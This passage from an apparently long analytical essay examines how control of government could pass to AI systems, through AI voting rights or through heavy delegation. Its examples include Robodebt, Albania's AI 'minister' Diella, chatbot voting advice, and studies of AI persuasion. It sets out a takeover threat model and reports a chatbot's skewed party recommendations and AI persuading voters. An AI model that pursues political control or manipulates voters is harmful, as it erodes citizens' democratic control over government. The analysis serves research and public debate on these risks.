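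Robodebt was simple automation, and no AI system took control. Ministers had approved and defended the scheme, and it continued through the federal elections of 2016 and 2019. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the scheme carried on.

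Deanna Amato then challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid organisation. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action later established that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 430,000 people. A royal commission set up after a change of government called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

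The court case was possible partly because anyone could repeat the calculation and see the mistake. Someone challenging an AI system's assessment would need records of how it reached the decision and an expert who could explain them. The government could obey the ruling because its staff could go back to asking for payslips. If a court found an automated tax system unlawful but nobody could collect taxes without it, the judges might hesitate to order it switched off.

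### Who can act, and how late

| Where to act | Who can act | Main cost | When it is probably too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right to vote | Legislators, and voters where a referendum is required | Injustice, if AI systems deserve the vote | When repeal needs AI votes |
| Limits on copying | Legislators and hardware regulators | Lost output and less freedom to reproduce | When AI voters can elect a government that lifts the limits |
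| Vote-sharing and other counting rules | Legislators, election officials and courts | Unequal votes for minds that may deserve equal ones | When AI voters can elect a government that changes the rules |
| AI contracts | Ministries and agencies | Higher prices and slower adoption | When no other supplier or method can do the work |
| Required human decisions | Legislators and regulators | Delay and extra staff | When officials can no longer judge AI advice |
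| Taxes on AI | Legislators, preferably in several countries | Higher prices and possible retaliation | When AI companies or foreign governments can block them |
| Retained staff | Ministries | Salaries for skills that are seldom needed | When nobody is left to train new staff |
| Appeals | Individuals, lawyers and courts | Legal fees and delay | When the government cannot carry out a ruling |

A few hundred legislators could block the main electoral routes to AI control, but a person who disagreed with them could do little alone. Many more people can act against delegation. Amato did so by challenging a single debt with a lawyer's help, but her case ended only one method in one agency. A country would need many such successes to limit delegation as a whole.

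### Undoing each transfer

The two transfers would be hard to reverse for opposite reasons. After an electoral transfer in a country that had delegated little to AI, humans would still know how to run the state, but they would lack the votes to take it back. An AI majority could give the vote to more AI systems, raise the limit on copies, and give each copy its own vote instead of a shared one. Human civil servants could refuse to cooperate, and power companies could cut off the data centres, but that would be a revolt against a lawful government.

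Shulman and Bostrom suggest preparing for this by creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve protections for humans and to design later generations that want the same. They point out that societies already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly and the British royal family. But they also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind's preferences so that it will consent, since many people would object to genetically engineering children in this way.

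A constitution could also slow an AI majority. Delaware amends its constitution only when two-thirds of each chamber approve a change in two consecutive Assemblies (Delaware House GOP, 2026). A similar rule could protect limits on AI votes until AI voters controlled two-thirds of the seats. But if legislators had already written AI voting into the constitution, the same rule would make AI voting harder for humans to remove.

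After heavy delegation, an all-human electorate would still have the legal power to take decisions back. It could elect a government that promised to do so, and parliament could pass the necessary law in a week. But the government might have nobody to carry out that law. If that remained true, the loss of control could meet Sienicki and Sienicki's condition for permanence, because people would have no realistic means of restoring their influence.

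The time needed to rebuild depends on how many experienced people remain. Suppose an agency needs 1,000 trained officials, and each one can train two others every two years. The number of officials then triples every two years. Starting with 50, the agency has enough after six years, and starting with only 5, it has enough after ten. With none, it would have to recruit from abroad, relearn the work from old records or let the AI systems train new officials. Even if the AI systems taught very well, the new officials would learn what counts as a good decision from the systems they were supposed to check.

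Even six years is longer than most parliamentary terms. The government would have to keep using AI while it trained people, pay for both, and persuade voters to support the plan at the next election before they had seen much benefit. It could make this easier by starting with one agency, since people can take back delegated decisions a few at a time.

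## Whether elections expose the transfer or give it cover

Voters will fund years of retraining for officials only if they know they have lost control of something. They might learn this from an election, which has a date, a count and a winner. But a fair election could also make a transfer of power to AI systems look so legitimate that people feel they have no right to resist it.

### What a vote on AI voting would bring into the open

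Elections could expose the transfer before any AI system votes, because legislators normally have to act in public to give AI systems the vote. Any party that expects to lose from the change has a reason to look for its worst consequences and publicize them. Delegation rarely produces such opponents, because few people campaign against a ministry's choice of software.

Once AI systems can vote, humans who dislike an election result can start organising for the next one. But because ballots are secret, they could not learn from an ordinary count how much AI votes had mattered. Suppose 40 million humans and 4 million AI systems vote. Humans prefer party B by 51% to 49%, but 90% of the AI systems vote for party A. Party A wins with 52.7% of all votes, and nobody can tell from the published result that most humans voted for party B.

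Officials could solve this by counting AI ballots separately. Germany does something similar in a sample of polling districts, where ballot papers carry a mark for the voter's sex and age group. Statisticians can then report how each group voted without identifying anyone. AI voters might object to a separate count, so legislators could most easily require one in the law that first gave AI systems the vote.

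### Why people might accept a lawful defeat

An election could give the transfer cover by discouraging resistance to it. Elections keep the peace because the losers accept the result, and democracies teach citizens, officials and judges to do so. Many people who would fight a coup would therefore hesitate to resist an AI majority, since disobeying the new government would look like an attack on democracy.

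Some institutions routinely defer to election winners. By convention, Britain's unelected House of Lords does not vote down bills that the governing party promised in its manifesto. If a party that won with AI votes had promised to lift the limit on copying, the Lords would be expected to let the bill through. Civil servants work for whichever party wins. Judges often leave disputed policies to legislators, as the Delaware judge did in the case about companies voting in Fenwick Island.

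The new government could also move in small, lawful steps. It might raise the copying quota, then shorten the time a copy must run before it may vote, then appoint judges who interpret the counting rules generously. Opponents could object to each step, but no single step would seem to justify defying an elected government. After the third step, the opponents might be unable to win an election.

Elections give this kind of cover only if people think the AI votes are genuine. If it emerged that a company had told copies of its AI how to vote, courts and officials would have good reason not to defer to the result. "Cover" also implies that there is something to hide. Anyone who agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that democratic principles would entitle a digital majority to political control would say that officials who obeyed that majority were doing their duty.

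The two arguments apply mostly at different times. Publicity helps opponents of AI voting before it becomes law, but it helps the winners after an AI victory, because everyone has seen that they won fairly.

### Elections in which only humans vote

Elections can give delegation cover too. When an elected minister signs a policy that an AI system wrote, the minister can say that the voters chose who should decide. AI-drafted bills would still go through the usual debates and votes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that legislators can question a human official about a decision, but might need more AI systems to review one made by an AI system.

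Regular changes of government could make the loss harder to notice. Voters who have just removed a government have good evidence that they still decide who holds office, and may assume they still decide policy too. In the pension story, they would probably blame the minister for breaking a promise and choose a different party next time. That party's minister would then get the same three options. Elections do not reliably expose much simpler failures either, since Australia's Robodebt scheme continued through two elections. In Hadshar's American scenario, elections continue after they have stopped restraining a small elite.

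In mixed cases, humans cast all the votes but an AI system gains some of the power. An elected government can appoint an AI system to office, a candidate can promise to obey one, and voters can ask one how to vote.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI-generated character. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for state contracts. The aim was to make the tenders "100% corruption-free".

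Diella addressed parliament from the chamber's screens on 18 September. According to DW, Diella said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, as Fortune (2025) reported. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* adds that the opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would answer for Diella's decisions. A presidential decree quoted by AI World makes the prime minister responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning".

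Diella's actual role has been much smaller than the one Rama announced. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a 2026 page from the government's press service, the Media and Information Agency, describes a new purchasing system in which AI is to support every stage but humans will still make the decisions. Rama says on the page that Diella is being prepared to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. Companies will no longer have to collect documents for each bid, because Diella will draw on more than 40 public registers. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister sets a target of the following autumn for bringing AI into public purchasing.

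None of these accounts names a tender that Diella has decided, though 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella presented the new system in a video message. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders.

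Albania's appointment of an AI minister was widely reported, but the title did not make clear who was making decisions. The publicity exaggerated how much control had been transferred. This could do harm later if people conclude that AI ministers are publicity stunts and pay less attention to one that does award contracts. Its decisions would carry the authority of an elected prime minister, although voters had not chosen it.

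### Candidates who promised to obey an AI system

A few candidates have openly asked voters to let AI govern. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018, promising to base policy on AI, and won about 4,000 votes, or roughly 9%. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would collect residents' views and turn them into policies. He received 179 votes, less than 0.5%. Victor Miller promised that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions if he became mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He won 327 of about 11,000 votes in the 2024 primary.

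All three were human candidates who told voters in advance what they intended, and very few people voted for them. This gives some support to the view that elections expose the transfer. But unknown candidates with unusual ideas seldom do well, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would respond to the same promise from a major party. They are no evidence of how voters would respond to a candidate who would rely on AI just as heavily but doesn't mention it.

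### Voters who ask a chatbot

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude about strategic voting, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a city council member, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. The official count shows how many people voted for Bass, but not whether any of them acted on advice.

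Using chatbots for political information is fairly common. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had done so. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered American voters, 15% planned to do so (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Asking for a recommendation is less popular. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of 1,000 American adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

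Good advice could give people more control over government, because many voters do not know which party agrees with them. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested this with survey data from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The respondents placed themselves on 11-point scales for taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only these answers and recommended a party to each person.

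To measure how well a party fits a voter, Atkinson and Saproza multiply the distance between them on each issue by the issue's importance, then add the results:

mismatch = Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

For example, a gap of three points on an issue of importance 5 adds 15 (3 × 5). Following Gemini's advice would have given just over half of the respondents a closer match and about 12% a worse one. For just over a third, Gemini picked the party they had already voted for. People with little education or interest in politics stood to gain most.

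Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample. A simple formula using the same answers and experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 19%, and 15% had voted for it. The far-left Die Linke got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the formula's. Atkinson and Saproza can only guess why. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts.

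This was a simulation, so nobody received the advice, and it covered only three issues, a small part of what people vote on. The bias still matters because it would push many people in the same direction, whereas many of the mistakes uninformed voters make on their own cancel out. Voters who all followed one chatbot would behave a little like a bloc of AI voters, even though humans cast every ballot.

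Small shifts can matter a lot in Germany, where a party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. The BSW, a party that Gemini almost never recommended, missed that threshold in 2025 by fewer than 10,000 votes. If it had reached 5%, the coalition that took office would not have had a majority.

### How well AI systems persuade

A chatbot can also try to change what voters want, and the evidence that it can do so has become much stronger since early 2025. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that, in an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, a chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a later experiment that began in August 2025, every AI model tested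 persuaded people more on immigration than the human alternative did.

AI systems are now also more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than that.

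The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. So a campaign could not close the gap just by hiring better speakers.

Bailey and Torres (2025) describe an experiment in *Nature* that tested more than 2,000 Americans' opinions about candidates rather than policies. About six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020, though Scientific American quotes a description of it as "not a huge effect". Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so a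 real campaign might produce different results (Nature Asia, 2025).

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to talk with an AI system about one of eight causes. The conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The systems that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In an election, AI might therefore affect who votes more than what people believe. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

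In a hypothetical election where 15% of voters consult a chatbot and it persuades 4% of them to switch from one party to its main rival, 0.6% of all voters switch. That changes the gap between the parties by 1.2 percentage points, enough to decide many close elections. Officials could recount every ballot by hand without finding anything wrong.

### AI proxies

Voters could go further and let an AI system cast their votes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, argues that elections give representatives very little information about what people want. A voter picks one candidate, who has to guess the voter's views on hundreds of questions. An AI proxy could learn those views, ask the voter about anything unclear, and vote far more often than a person has time to. It could also choose between several versions of a proposal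 instead of only accepting or rejecting one. If everyone had an equally good proxy, people who rarely vote today might have as much say as those who always do.

The same excerpt lists serious risks. A proxy could misunderstand its owner, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. People could also lose the habit of forming political opinions, which they develop partly by arguing with others.

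Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) develop this last objection in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. When citizens discuss a question, they learn facts, change their minds and become more willing to accept a result they dislike. A proxy that votes according to its owner's existing opinions skips this process. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland would use AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions among citizens, but keep it separate from formal decisions.

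Lavi, who proposes a proxy for every citizen, also warns that manipulators could target the news sources the proxies read and that digital voting could endanger the secret ballot. Lavi adds that constitutional principles would need separate, slower procedures. Lavi worries most that only powerful people could introduce the system, and they would have to give up their power to do so.

Proxy errors are more dangerous when they favor the same side. Suppose 48% of citizens support a bill. If every proxy has a 10% chance of misreading its owner, whichever side the owner is on, the bill gets about 48.4% and fails, as it should. If the proxies instead mistake 10% of opponents for supporters and make no other errors, the bill gets 53.2% and passes. The votes would be counted correctly in both cases, so the errors could be found only by comparing the votes with what citizens wanted.

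### How often voters stop a slow decline

Elected governments have often weakened democracy through legal steps, and their record gives some idea of whether voters notice in time. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How Democracies Prevail*, studied democracies since 1900 and found that most avoided serious decline, but once one began, only about one democracy in five escaped breakdown.

That figure measures voters' alertness only indirectly, because it includes countries where soldiers rather than elected leaders ended democracy and leaves out those where voters removed a dangerous government before it had done much damage. It still suggests that elections often fail as a remedy once the damage is substantial.

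In Venezuela, for example, Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and voters approved a new constitution a year later. In 2004, his allies in the legislature passed an ordinary law that enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, and filled the new seats with supporters. The opposition won two-thirds of the legislature in December 2015, after Chávez had died and shortages and inflation had turned many people against his successor. By then, the court could block almost everything the new legislature did.

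Venezuelans could see each of these steps, and a large majority eventually voted for change, but only 11 years after the law that made their vote ineffective. A human electorate could also act too late if it turned against AI voting only after AI voters had helped choose the judges.

### Seeing an event and seeing what it means

The Venezuelan court law was public, but most voters understood its significance only much later. The same could happen if a legislature gave the vote to a few thousand brain emulations. Newspapers would report it, but the next election would look almost the same as the last, so warnings about copying emulations might seem exaggerated until AI votes decided an election.

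Elections reliably show when a government lost office and who replaced it. They help people understand what the change means only if campaigners raise that question and explain it well, and a general election mixes it with taxes, prices and the candidates' personalities.

A referendum can separate the question of AI voting from the other issues in an election. In 2007, Venezuelans narrowly rejected constitutional changes that would have let Chávez run for president indefinitely, a year after re-electing him by a wide margin. Voters approved ending term limits in a second referendum in 2009, so a single refusal may not last. Still, a referendum on AI voting would at least force both sides to explain what the change would do.

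Delegation produces no event for voters to judge, but a government could create one by testing ministries with their AI systems switched off and publishing the results several months before a general election. If the pension office failed, opposition parties could campaign on the failure.
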